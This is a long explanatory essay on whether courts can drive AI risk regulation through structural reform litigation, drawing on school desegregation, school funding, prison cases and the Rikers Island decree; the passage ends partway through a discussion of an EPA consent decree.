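# Can courts drive the regulation of AI risk when legislatures fail to act?

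## What is structural reform litigation, and why look to it for AI?

Structural reform litigation seeks to change how an institution works, under a court's supervision, and not only to compensate a victim. It took shape in the United States after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held segregated public schools unconstitutional and left federal judges to oversee their integration. By the 1970s judges were also giving detailed orders to prisons, mental hospitals and employers, and keeping cases open for years to make sure the defendants obeyed. This history is relevant to people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because a judge has to rule on a plaintiff's sound claim whether or not a legislature has acted.

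### Two kinds of lawsuit

The standard description comes from Harvard law professor Abram Chayes's *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). He started from lawyers' traditional picture of a lawsuit, in which two parties fight over something that has already happened and one of them wins. The remedy follows from the wrong, so a driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg pays what the broken leg cost. The judgment affects only the parties and ends the court's involvement. The parties choose the issues and find the evidence, while the judge acts as a neutral umpire. Chayes admitted that this sketch was overdrawn, but he thought lawyers still reasoned from it.

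The cases he saw in the federal trial courts looked different. Plaintiffs were suing to enforce a policy in the Constitution or a statute, and they usually wanted to change how an institution would behave in the future. He called this public law litigation. Its parties are numerous and hard to define, since a new plan for a school system affects thousands of people who never hired a lawyer and who may not want the same thing. In Norwalk, Connecticut, Black and Puerto Rican parents whom the court had treated as a single group of plaintiffs split over a plan that bused only minority pupils. The factual questions also differ, because the judge must predict what will work in a school next year rather than establish a past fact, such as who ran a red light.

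The largest difference is the remedy. Suppose a mental patient proves that a state hospital has denied him a right to treatment. Ordering the superintendent to "cease to deny" it does not provide the treatment. Somebody has to design a treatment program, and the judge has to approve it and then monitor whether the hospital carries it out. Chayes concluded that the trial judge had become a "policy planner and manager".

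He called his claims preliminary hypotheses with impressionistic support. His main statistic is that cases that arose under federal law or involved the US government made up 72% of filings in the federal trial courts in 1974, up from 53% in 1940, but this doesn't measure how many ended in supervised reform. His examples are better evidence, and they show that judges used these methods on private business as well as on government. Steel companies accepted court decrees on job discrimination in 1974. Between 1870 and 1933, federal judges reorganized more than 1,000 railroads through receivers, people to whom a court transfers the power to run all or part of an institution.

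That history matters for AI, where most of the likely defendants are companies. The comparison is weaker for the law that plaintiffs would enforce. Schools and prisons had to obey the Constitution, but it mostly does not bind private firms, and the United States has no general AI safety statute to take its place.

### From complaint to release

A structural case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs state what the defendant does and which law it breaks. A court will hear them only if they have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. If the danger is urgent, they can immediately ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who ignores one risks penalties for contempt, even if the order was mistaken. Chayes thought an injunction constrains a defendant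 far more than the prospect of damages does.

Next the judge or a jury decides whether the defendant broke the law. Many cases never get that far, because the parties agree on a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce as a court order. The terms can range widely. *Judge Harry Pregerson's Quest for Justice for All* (Johnson, 2022) describes a decree that governed the building of the Century Freeway in Los Angeles. The decree covered the road, affordable housing for the residents the road displaced, and fair access to well-paid construction jobs.

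The two sides bargain over the remedy even when the plaintiffs have won. According to Chayes, the judge asks the parties to agree on an order, or asks one of them for a draft. Whoever writes the draft shows it to the opponent early, knowing the opponent will get to object. The defendant would rather concede something than risk what the judge might impose. The plaintiffs prefer terms the defendant will carry out willingly to harsher ones it will honor only on paper. If the talks fail, the judge can appoint a special master, a person who does part of the court's work, such as finding facts or drafting a remedy. Special masters drafted the plan for desegregating Boston's schools. In Louisville, the judge held no formal hearings and wrote the plan himself in a working conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer.

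Supervising compliance with the order then takes a long time. Judges often rely on a monitor, an outsider who checks and reports on whether the defendant is obeying, though practice varies a good deal. In Atlanta a biracial committee oversaw the school plan, and the parties had to take any dispute to the committee before the judge would consider it. In a 1971 case elsewhere in Georgia, the judge paid a surprise visit. If the defendant disobeys, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, which usually means fines and can mean jail for an official. Where lesser measures have failed, the judge can appoint a receiver, as the railroad judges did. The judge releases the defendant once satisfied that it has complied, or that circumstances have changed so much that the order no longer makes sense. Until then, either side can ask the judge to change the order.

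### Five ways a court can affect AI risk

Long-term supervision is only part of what a court can do about AI. A judge can also order a company to change, order a government to regulate, make harm expensive, make facts public and, often without meaning to, put pressure on legislators.

An order to a company comes closest to the cases Chayes described, and one AI case has already ended in something like it on a small scale. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had screened out older applicants. The settlement combined money with mandatory reforms, according to two University of Florida students, Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*. But iTutorGroup was an employer that used an automated system, not a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models). Governments can also bring a broader claim.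 A state attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, can sue a company for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. The remedy is abatement, which can be an order to change conduct, a payment to undo the damage, or both.

A court can order a government to regulate only if a statute or constitutional right already requires the government to do so. Typically, a legislature has told an agency to write a rule, the agency has not written it, and plaintiffs ask a judge to enforce the duty.

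Tort law, which is largely made by judges, decides when someone who causes harm must pay for it. The threat of having to pay can influence even companies that never go to court, provided they expect they would lose there. Early results in AI cases are mixed. Chelle and Ahmad report that a federal judge let negligence claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and that the parties then agreed to settle. They also report that a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over a false statement by its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly because the company had repeatedly warned users about errors.

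Litigation brings out facts through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. AI companies are secretive about their internal operations, so discovery could matter as much as verdicts. But a company can sometimes avoid a demand for information. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. OpenAI tried to move the case from state to federal court, and the federal judge ordered it to name the members of the limited liability company that Walters had sued. OpenAI withdrew its request, the case went back to state court, and the names stayed private. The order concerned jurisdiction, not safety, but a company could try the same maneuver whenever it can abandon the step that triggered the demand.

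A lawsuit can give legislators a witness and a story. Karla Ortiz, a plaintiff in a suit against the image-generator company Stability AI, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2023. Lawsuits sometimes also lead legislators to act against plaintiffs. Solow-Niederman points to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most suits over what their users post. Congress wrote it in response to two early court cases.

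### What legislatures had done by late 2026

The case for turning to courts usually starts from the premise that legislatures have not acted. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, wrote in May 2026 that states had enacted only a few AI bills and that Congress had yet to act. They understated what the states had done. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enactments. Chelle and Ahmad, using a different tally, count 1,080 bills and stress that most of them failed. Most bills failed on either count, but almost 150 new laws in a year is hardly inaction. Many of the state laws are narrow, however. Nearly all states prohibit intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material.

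The pace held in 2026, although President Trump had warned the states not to regulate AI. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports that nearly every state with a legislative session that year had AI bills. Jones writes for a trade association of technology firms that wants a single national approach and so has a motive to emphasize how many state rules there are and how much they differ. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), counted nearly 100 bills that year on chatbots alone.

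The three states that matter most for the risks of the most capable models, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois has also passed a requirement that certain large frontier developers undergo independent audits, according to Jones. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But requiring a developer to publish its safety plan doesn't establish how safe a model must be, and if someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the plan was good enough.

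Courts can also block AI laws that legislatures have passed. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges have blocked California's and Hawaii's election-deepfake laws because the laws were so broad that they could deter parody and satire.

The premise that legislatures have failed to act fits Europe least. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, a single law that applies across sectors and bases its requirements on the level of risk. European plaintiffs and regulators therefore start with a statute, as the plaintiffs in Chayes's cases did.

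Congress best fits the description of a legislature that has failed to act. It has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, after a victim notifies them, but it has passed no comprehensive statute on AI safety. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. That month, Senate negotiators were seeking a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do the same for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Under preemption, federal law displaces state law,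 including state tort law. Depending on how Congress words it, a preemption clause can bar injured people's lawsuits as well as state statutes, so a federal act that filled the gap that had drawn plaintiffs to the courts might also narrow the courts' role.

The federal government has a voluntary scheme instead of a statute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a framework for dealing with frontier developers before they release a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and developers may then give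 the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so a developer that declines to take part does not violate it.

The premise that legislatures have failed to act is roughly right about Congress but not about legislatures in general, since three states have already set some safety rules for frontier models. A plaintiff could ask a court to set standards where those rules leave gaps, but Congress may yet pass a law that rules this out.

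### Do courts already regulate AI?

Solow-Niederman objects to the habit of treating legislatures as the bodies that regulate and courts as the bodies that settle disputes. She argues that courts are already regulating AI and that policymakers fail to recognize it. One reason is that a judge who resolves a new kind of dispute announces a principle that later judges will apply. Another is that the ruling changes what other companies do. Some will read a ruling for the defendant as permission to gather data in the same way, while a ruling for the plaintiff may lead them to settle or drop a product.

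Solow-Niederman's evidence consists of 14 suits over generative AI filed in American courts by October 1, 2023, most of them about copyright. Although copyright is a statute, she argues that judges do more than apply Congress's rules, because Congress deliberately left much of the rulemaking to them, above all in fair use, the defense that permits some copying without a license.

Solow-Niederman does not claim that courts regulate well. Working from one real dispute can keep a judge from speculating, and even a losing case can draw public attention to a problem. But the facts of one case can also mislead. In its complaint against Stability AI, the photo agency Getty Images set a football photograph beside an AI-generated image in which a player's leg bends unnaturally. A judge might recoil from the image, though its ugliness has no bearing on whether the company infringed a copyright. Early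 cases can also have too much influence on later ones. Solow-Niederman worried that judges in generative AI cases might rely on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, even though it concerned a legal search engine that did not use generative AI. In February 2025, the trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defense.

She is most concerned about who sues, and where. Established authors, artists and large companies brought many of the early cases, and most were in a single federal district in Northern California. People with less tangible injuries have a harder time. In a suit against the software platform GitHub, the judge dismissed the privacy claims for lack of standing because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at stake. Her main proposal, which she admits is counterintuitive, is more litigation, from a wider range of plaintiffs and in more places, along with narrow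 rulings from the judges who reach a new question first.

Much of this argument depends on how Solow-Niederman defines regulation. Her definition, borrowed from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is the constraining effect of any action or policy, whether or not anyone intended it. Under that definition, courts inevitably regulate AI, and so do insurers and investors. It is harder to say whether judges constrain developers enough to make a dangerous system safer, and 14 suits, mostly about copyright, cannot settle that question.

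Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, presents a larger collection of cases, "AI on Trial", which contains 500 court and administrative rulings from 39 countries and jurisdictions. She included a case only if AI played a direct or materially significant part in it, and she classified each one by hand. She too concludes that courts are already regulating AI. Her dataset shows that judges in many countries now regularly handle cases involving AI, but the mix of cases gives less support to the idea that they are controlling its risks. The largest category, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession itself, and it grew from three cases in 2021 to 32 in 2024. In one case, a Brazilian lawyer filed a petition with 43 precedents that an AI model had invented. A judge who punishes that lawyer regulates how lawyers behave without placing any obligation on the model's developer.

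Intellectual property comes next, with 56 cases, followed by the use of AI by public administrations, with 49. The administrative cases most closely resemble structural reform litigation because they challenge how a public body makes decisions. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a visa objected that immigration officials had relied on Chinook, software designed to speed up their work. The court upheld the refusal because a human officer had made the final decision.

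## What did court orders change in prisons and schools?

Schools and prisons offer better evidence of whether court orders change behavior than a count of AI rulings does. American judges have supervised them for so long, and in so many places, that researchers can compare the states and districts under court order with the rest. The results are mixed. Desegregation plans kept more Black teenagers in school, and court-ordered funding raised the wages that poor children later earned. Fewer prisoners died in states whose whole prison system came under a federal order. But in New York City's jails on Rikers Island, violence rose in the years after the city promised a federal judge to reduce it.

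### Desegregation before and after 1964

*Brown* set no deadline for integrating schools. In a second ruling in 1955, the Supreme Court told local federal judges to see that districts integrated "with all deliberate speed". In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg tracked the share of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy who attended school with any white children.

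| School year | Black children in school with white children |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

Ten years after *Brown*, about one Black child in 100 in the South had a white schoolmate. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let federal officials withhold money from segregated districts, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased the amount they could withhold. Rosenberg concludes that *Brown* by itself changed almost nothing in Southern schools, and that integration began when Congress and the president made federal money depend on it.

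His figures are convincing for the first decade but harder to interpret after that, because courts and officials were then both pushing for desegregation. The steepest rise, from 32% to 86%, came between the 1968–69 and 1970–71 school years. In 1968 the Supreme Court had rejected a "freedom of choice" plan, under which each family picked a school and most Black pupils stayed where they were. In 1969 it ordered districts in Mississippi to integrate at once, although the Nixon administration had asked for more time. Judges seem to have achieved a good deal once federal money was at stake, after achieving very little alone.

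School desegregation plans appear to have reduced dropout rates among Black students. The economist Jonathan Guryan used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to compare districts that desegregated between those years with districts that did so earlier or later. Since all of them desegregated at some point, they were probably more alike than districts with a plan and districts without one. Black dropout rates fell by two to three percentage points more in the districts that desegregated in the 1970s, and white rates did not change significantly (Guryan 2004, *Desegregation and Black Dropout Rates*). In a working paper of the same title, Guryan (2001) estimated that the plans accounted for about half of the decade's fall in Black dropout rates. He cautioned that some of his larger estimates may reflect mean reversion, the tendency of unusually bad figures to improve on their own.

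Some of this progress has since reversed. The share of the South's Black students in majority-white schools has fallen from a peak of about 42% to 27%, according to the Civil Rights Project's *Black Segregation Matters*. Dropout rates rose where judges lifted desegregation orders, according to Chalkbeat's *When school districts resegregate, more black and Hispanic students drop out*.

### School funding

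American school districts have traditionally raised much of their money from local property taxes, so districts with expensive houses could spend more on each pupil. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that this did not violate the federal Constitution. Plaintiffs turned to state constitutions, many of which require the legislature to provide a system of public schools. From the early 1970s, some state courts ordered legislatures to change their funding formulas.

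It is hard to tell whether the extra money helped pupils. Children in well-funded schools often have richer parents, which makes money look more effective than it is, but governments also send additional funds to struggling schools, which makes it look less effective. *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes* (Jackson, Johnson and Persico, 2015) gets around both problems by using the dates of the court-ordered reforms. Someone who was already 18 when the court ruled had left school too early to benefit, while a five-year-old in the same district would spend all twelve school years under the new formula. The paper compares such age groups within a district, then checks whether the gap between them was wider where the reform raised spending more. Its data come from a national sample of children whom researchers followed into adulthood.

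They estimated that spending 10% more per pupil in each of the twelve years led to 0.27 more years of completed education, 7.25% higher wages and a fall of 3.67 percentage points in the share of people who were poor in a given year of adulthood. The effects were much larger for children from low-income families. The schools had spent the money on more teachers per pupil, higher salaries and a longer school year, all of which could plausibly produce such results.

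This is about the best evidence that a court order can improve lives decades later. But it measures only the effect of money that reached the schools, and courts could not always get it there. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* (Boylan and Mocan, 2014) cites earlier research in which orders to equalize school funding succeeded only where they matched the political and social values of the state's citizens. The paper notes that Alabama's supreme court held that the state's funding system violated children's rights, then decided that it had no power to devise a remedy.

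### California's prisons

In prison cases judges went further and sometimes took over part of the institution. The best-known example began in 2001, when prisoners in California sued over their medical care. The next year the state agreed to a court order requiring it to improve that care. By 2005 it had made little progress, and the trial judge, Thelton Henderson, found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days on average. He transferred control of prison medical care from the state to a receiver, who started work in 2006 with authority over hiring, pay and purchasing.

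The receiver could hire doctors, but he had no space for them. Prisons designed for about 80,000 people held roughly twice as many. According to testimony that the Supreme Court later cited, up to 50 sick inmates at one prison waited for treatment in a 12-by-20-foot space for as long as five hours. In a separate case over mental health care, a special master reported in 2007 that crowding was undoing years of slow improvement. Lawyers in both cases then asked for an order to reduce crowding, which only a three-judge panel can issue under federal law.

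In 2009 a panel of judges ordered California to cut its prison population to 137.5% of design capacity within two years. The obvious alternative was to spend more on prisons, but the state was in a fiscal crisis. The judges wrote that they would be reluctant to direct money to prisons when the state had already cut schools and services for the needy "to the breaking point" (quoted in Boylan and Mocan). The Supreme Court upheld the cap by five votes to four in *Brown v. Plata* (2011), which meant removing as many as 46,000 people from the prisons. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called the order perhaps the most radical injunction in the country's history.

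The order capped California's prison population but let the state decide how to meet the cap. In 2011 the legislature moved responsibility for many lower-level offenders to the counties, and in 2014 voters reduced some drug and theft felonies to misdemeanors. The state missed its original deadline but got below the cap in early 2015. Improving care has taken much longer. In 2025, nineteen years after the first receiver began, a receiver was still responsible for medical care, though he had returned day-to-day control at many prisons to the state. That year the judge in the mental health case moved to put a receiver in charge of mental health care too.

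### What prison orders did on average

The effects in California may have been larger or smaller than usual. Boylan and Mocan estimated the average effect in the twelve states, eight of them in the South, whose entire prison systems came under a federal court order between 1970 and 1985. Using data from 1951 to 2006, they compared changes in those states with changes in states without such an order. Under a court order, operating spending per prisoner rose by about 27%. The death rate among prisoners fell by 20%, or about six fewer deaths a year in an average state, and the number of prisoners per resident fell by 12%.

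The extra prison spending came at the expense of poor families, whose cash assistance dropped by about 22%. State revenue did not rise, and spending on schools and roads did not fall. Neither prison nor welfare budgets returned to their old levels when the courts withdrew. Nobody in a prison case represents welfare recipients, so the judge does not hear from them.

The effects were also largely confined to the 1970s. After 1980, orders raised operating expenditure by less and had no significant effect on construction or the number of prisoners. The estimated effect on deaths also nearly disappeared, though it is imprecise. Boylan and Mocan note that civil rights organizations and the Justice Department had backed the early suits but later withdrew much of their support. These figures are less reliable than those on school funding because the states that judges chose to supervise were not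 a random sample and the death rates are not adjusted for prisoners' ages.

The results are more discouraging across a larger set of cases. *If You Build It, They Will Fill It* (Guetzkow and Schoon, 2015) examined 80 federal suits over prison crowding filed between 1969 and 1996, including the twelve statewide ones. Plaintiffs won some relief in 70 of them. In the years after a ruling or settlement, states spent more on construction but did not admit fewer prisoners or release more of them. Construction spending rose by $3.23 per resident over two years, a very large increase given the annual average of $7.71. Crowding did not fall, even five years later, because the states filled the new cells.

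Guetzkow and Schoon explain this with a theory from research on employment discrimination, where companies met vague legal duties with grievance procedures and training courses that courts came to accept as compliance, whether or not discrimination declined. In the prison cases, the Constitution prohibited cruel and unusual punishment but did not specify how much space a prisoner needs. Judges took a standard from the corrections profession, most often 60 square feet per person. Prison officials therefore helped define what counted as obeying the order, and they had an interest in larger budgets. Florida put up wooden shacks full of cots, which raised the official number of beds although nobody slept in them. Across all the states, Guetzkow and Schoon found a small drop in measured crowding in the year of a court action. It came entirely from increases in prisons' official capacity that were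 unrelated to new spending, and they suspect that officials were relabeling single cells as doubles.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether litigation reduced the number of people in prison. This may be partly because they cover different orders. When an order covers one prison, the state can move inmates to another, which is much harder when the order covers the whole system. Guetzkow and Schoon also controlled for how crowded the prisons already were, but Boylan and Mocan did not. Both studies found weaker effects on spending in later years.

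### Rikers Island

The clearest current example of a court order that did not work is the one covering New York City's jails. *Nunez v. City of New York* was the sixth class action over guards' use of force there, according to *Opinion and Order on Motion for Contempt* by Laura Taylor Swain (2024), the federal judge in charge of the case. Individual suits had not solved the problem either. In fiscal year 2022 alone, the city paid $37.2 million over claims against its correction department.

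The city settled *Nunez* in 2015 by accepting a consent decree with hundreds of provisions and a monitor, Steve Martin. His team has since filed more than 50 reports and made over 700 recommendations. When the department fell short, the parties negotiated further orders, three in 2020 and 2021 and an "Action Plan" in 2022. By the end of 2021, the monitor thought the number of provisions was part of the problem. He warned that trying to carry out hundreds of them without setting priorities would "immobilize the Department" when it could not yet manage basic tasks such as deploying and supervising its staff.

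Swain was slow to punish the city. In March 2023 she declined to hold it in contempt over one provision, partly because she did not want to distract officials from more basic repairs. In November 2024 she found it in contempt of 18 provisions. The city barely disputed the facts. The decree was meant to make the jails safer, but they became more dangerous. Guards used force 3.96 times per 100 detainees in 2016 and 9.33 times in 2023, and stabbings, self-harm and deaths were also more frequent than when the decree began. Nobody can say what would have happened without the decree, because there is no comparable jail and the pandemic came in the middle.

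The judge then moved from supervising the department toward running it. She decided to appoint a "remediation manager" who would report to her and could take all actions necessary to end the contempt (Swain, *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, 2025). In January 2026 she chose Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Order*, 2026). He has seven years or less to fix the jails (Prison Legal News, *Judge Orders Rikers Manager Must Fix Jail in Seven Years Or Less*, 2026).

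Deml's first plan, from July 2026, starts with very basic matters. During his first days, one officer left both doors of a food pantry unlocked, another abandoned his post, and more than two dozen detainees from two housing units fought with broomsticks and mop buckets. By the next day both units were operating as before, Kaye reports in *Remediation manager finds ‘chaotic’ conditions as Rikers reform effort begins*. Deml set deadlines running to June 2027 and warned that he would intervene more deeply if the department missed them.

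He had unusually good conditions, since the mayor and the correction commissioner both said they wanted reform. But in September the commissioner's chief of staff told managers to share no "idea, strategy, or work" with the monitor or Deml until the commissioner had heard about it. Staff also had to send a deputy commissioner minutes of every conversation with the two oversight teams. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reports that the monitor found out from an anonymous tip. The department suspended the rule about minutes after a day. Swain reminded the department that her orders gave the monitor direct access to every employee, including in private. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who has been a court monitor, told Kost that a monitor who hears only from the commissioner gets a "tilted, packaged, edited view".

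Even with access, the monitor did not always know what was happening. In October his team learned of a 2023 memo under which officers had been strip-searching detainees in one unit far more often than department policy allowed. Kost (2026) reports in *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* that the memo had circulated for more than three years. The Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed on September 30, concludes that the constitutional violations persist and that some may have worsened.

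### Why some orders worked

Rosenberg explains failures of this kind by arguing that courts face three constraints when they try to change society. Judges can act only on rights that the law already recognizes, and the Constitution contains few that would require large reforms. They are not independent enough to defy the other branches for long, because politicians appoint them and Congress can rewrite statutes. They also have no means of carrying out their own decisions.

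Boylan and Mocan explain that most state constitutions allow money to leave the treasury only if the legislature appropriates it. A federal judge who wants a state to spend more on prisons must therefore persuade the legislature. After one set of court orders, California's legislature approved new prison buildings but then provided no additional money for them.

Rosenberg thinks courts can overcome these constraints when precedent supports change, many politicians support it, and the public is favorable or at least not strongly opposed. He thinks change also requires a reward for acting, a penalty for not acting, a market that supplies what officials will not, or a court order that gives cover to officials who already wanted to do what it requires. Guetzkow and Schoon found this last mechanism in the prison cases. Corrections departments compete with other agencies for money, and a director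 who had lost a lawsuit could cite the federal court's order when asking the legislature for funds. Florida's director welcomed the suit for that reason, although he was formally the defendant.

The political scientist Michael McCann objects that Rosenberg looks for the effects of litigation in the wrong place. In *Rights at Work* (1994), he studied the campaign to pay jobs held mostly by women as much as jobs of similar value held mostly by men. The campaign did poorly in court. Washington State's employee union won a large judgment in 1983 and lost it on appeal two years later. But activists had used the suits to recruit members, attract press coverage and frighten employers, and the state agreed to raise women's pay even after winning the appeal. McCann concludes that a lawsuit can mobilize people who then get results through bargaining and politics. Rosenberg had looked for effects like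 these after *Brown* and found few. For instance, he found no lasting increase in press coverage of civil rights. Both could be right about their own cases, since the women in McCann's study already had unions that could use a lawsuit in bargaining.

Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin disagree with Rosenberg more directly. In *Judicial Policy Making and the Modern State* (1998), they argue that federal judges successfully made national prison policy. Until the 1960s, courts almost always refused to hear complaints about prison conditions. Within about fifteen years, judges had banned whipping and torture devices in Arkansas and dismantled the Southern prison farms where armed inmates guarded other inmates. The phrase "cruel and unusual punishments" does not specify how many nurses a prison needs, so judges borrowed rules from professional associations and the federal prison system. Feeley and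 Rubin call this policymaking and defend it as a normal part of a judge's job.

Their account is compatible with that of Guetzkow and Schoon, who also credit the litigation with large improvements in health care, discipline and food. Judges were good at stopping particular cruelties and bringing backward prisons up to a standard that better ones already met. They were much less successful at reducing crowding, which depends on police, prosecutors and legislators who were not defendants.

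In *The Nature of Supreme Court Power* (2011), Matthew Hall examined whether behavior changed after major Supreme Court decisions. It usually did when lower courts could carry out the ruling themselves, for example by refusing to convict people under a law the Court had struck down. When a ruling depended on officials outside the courts, it usually worked only if it was popular. This pattern fits much of what happened in prisons and schools. Desegregation in the 1950s met neither condition, since it needed the cooperation of Southern school boards and most white Southerners hated it.

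Hall studied Supreme Court rulings rather than long-running supervision by a trial judge, and his rule fits prisons poorly. Prisoners are unpopular and judges do not run prisons, so the rule would predict that court orders fail almost everywhere. The successes suggest that the attitude of the people who carry out an order can matter more than public opinion. Rikers in 2026 shows that leaders' good intentions are not enough if their organization cannot carry out the order.

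### What carries over to AI

Rosenberg's first constraint is tighter for AI because the Constitution binds schools and prisons but mostly not private companies. Plaintiffs will have to rely on tort law, consumer protection statutes and whatever safety laws legislatures pass, and judges can order only what those laws allow.

In other ways a company may be easier to compel than a state. It controls its own budget, so no legislature has to approve the money for compliance. Its owners pay any fines for contempt, whereas New York's taxpayers bear the cost of what happens on Rikers. A company can also withdraw a product, but a city has to keep running a jail while reforming it. On Hall's account, the most dependable orders would be those that judges can enforce themselves, such as damages or a ban on selling a particular system. An order to redesign a model would depend on the company's engineers,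 much as an order to reform a jail depends on its guards.

The speed at which AI products change is a bigger problem. A jail's job hardly changes, so a rule about supervising detainees that made sense in 2015 still makes sense in 2026. But AI developers replace their main products within months, so a decree as detailed as the one in *Nunez* would soon describe systems that the company no longer runs.

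Judges in prison cases could also borrow standards that the better prisons already met. AI has fewer settled standards, and developers write many of the existing safety policies and tests. Guetzkow and Schoon found symbolic compliance in this kind of situation. If a company's own evaluation determines whether its model is safe enough, the company can comply on paper by changing the evaluation, just as a prison official can by changing a cell's official capacity.

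California's cap avoided some of this because it set a target that outsiders could check with a headcount. Some AI harms might also be counted, such as cases where a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt themselves. That doesn't work for the gravest risks, because the disaster an order is meant to prevent may never have happened before. A judge would instead have to require precautions, such as tests, security measures and reporting lines, and then find out whether the company was taking them. At Rikers, a monitor with a legal right to question any employee took three years to discover a written policy. He learned of the attempt to control what staff told him only because someone in the department informed him. A monitor at an AI company would depend at least as much on employees who could speak to him without their managers' knowledge.

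## Can a court make a government regulate?

A court order that makes a government agency write a rule can change a whole industry rather than one company, and the agency's own scientists and engineers do the technical work. American judges regularly issue such orders when an agency neglects a duty set by statute, but Congress has told no agency to set safety rules for frontier AI, so a US court has little to enforce. Courts in the Netherlands, Pakistan, India and Brazil have gone further by relying on constitutional or human rights. But India's Supreme Court, which once made all of Delhi's buses switch fuels, has turned away three petitions about AI since December 2025.

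### What US law lets a judge order

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how U.S. federal agencies make decisions. Under section 706(1), courts must "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this section does not give courts general permission to enforce the goals Congress sets for an agency.

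An environmental group sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage parts of Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau to keep those areas suitable for protection, but the court unanimously ruled against the group. A plaintiff must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, such as issuing a rule or deciding on a license. Keeping land suitable for protection is a goal, and Congress had left the bureau to decide how to reach it.

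Even a plaintiff who meets both conditions can usually win only a deadline for the agency to act. Justice Scalia's opinion gives the example of a 1996 statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. A judge could have ordered the commission to issue the rules promptly but could not have dictated their content. Scalia feared that a judge who enforced a broad goal would have to decide whether the agency was meeting it and end up running the agency day to day. He also refused to hold the bureau to its own published plan to monitor the vehicles, partly because he thought agencies would respond by writing vaguer plans.

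Within these limits, suits over missed deadlines are routine. Seven major environmental statutes let citizens bring them against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *Environmental Litigation* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO found that nine of the 32 major rules EPA issued between mid-2008 and mid-2013 followed settlements of such suits. None of the settlements fixed what a rule would say, though some members of the public had worried that advocacy groups and friendly officials were using them to make policy. EPA officials told GAO that the suits affected when they issued rules, not which rules they issued.

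A suit can take much longer when the parties disagree about whether the duty exists. In November 2026 a federal appeals court was still considering whether EPA must set standards for all types of incinerators. Two environmental groups say the agency has refused to do so for 25 years, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*.

### The Flannery decree

The strongest American success began with a statute full of deadlines. In 1972 Congress gave EPA 90 days to list toxic water pollutants and only months more to set limits for them with "an ample margin of safety". Law professor Oliver Houck writes in *The Regulation of Toxic Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act* (1991) that EPA did not start the list until environmental groups sued. In 1973 it named nine pollutants and proposed limits for them, but it gave up after hearings the next spring because it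 thought the evidence was too weak to support final limits. Houck largely blames the task itself, since scientists could not say how much of most chemicals was safe and a limit near zero might have closed an entire industry.

By 1975 five environmental groups had brought four suits against EPA. The agency settled them, and Judge Thomas Flannery approved the agreement in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Train* (1976). EPA promised that by the end of 1979 it would write rules covering 65 pollutants or groups of pollutants from 21 industries. Factories would have to comply by mid-1983.

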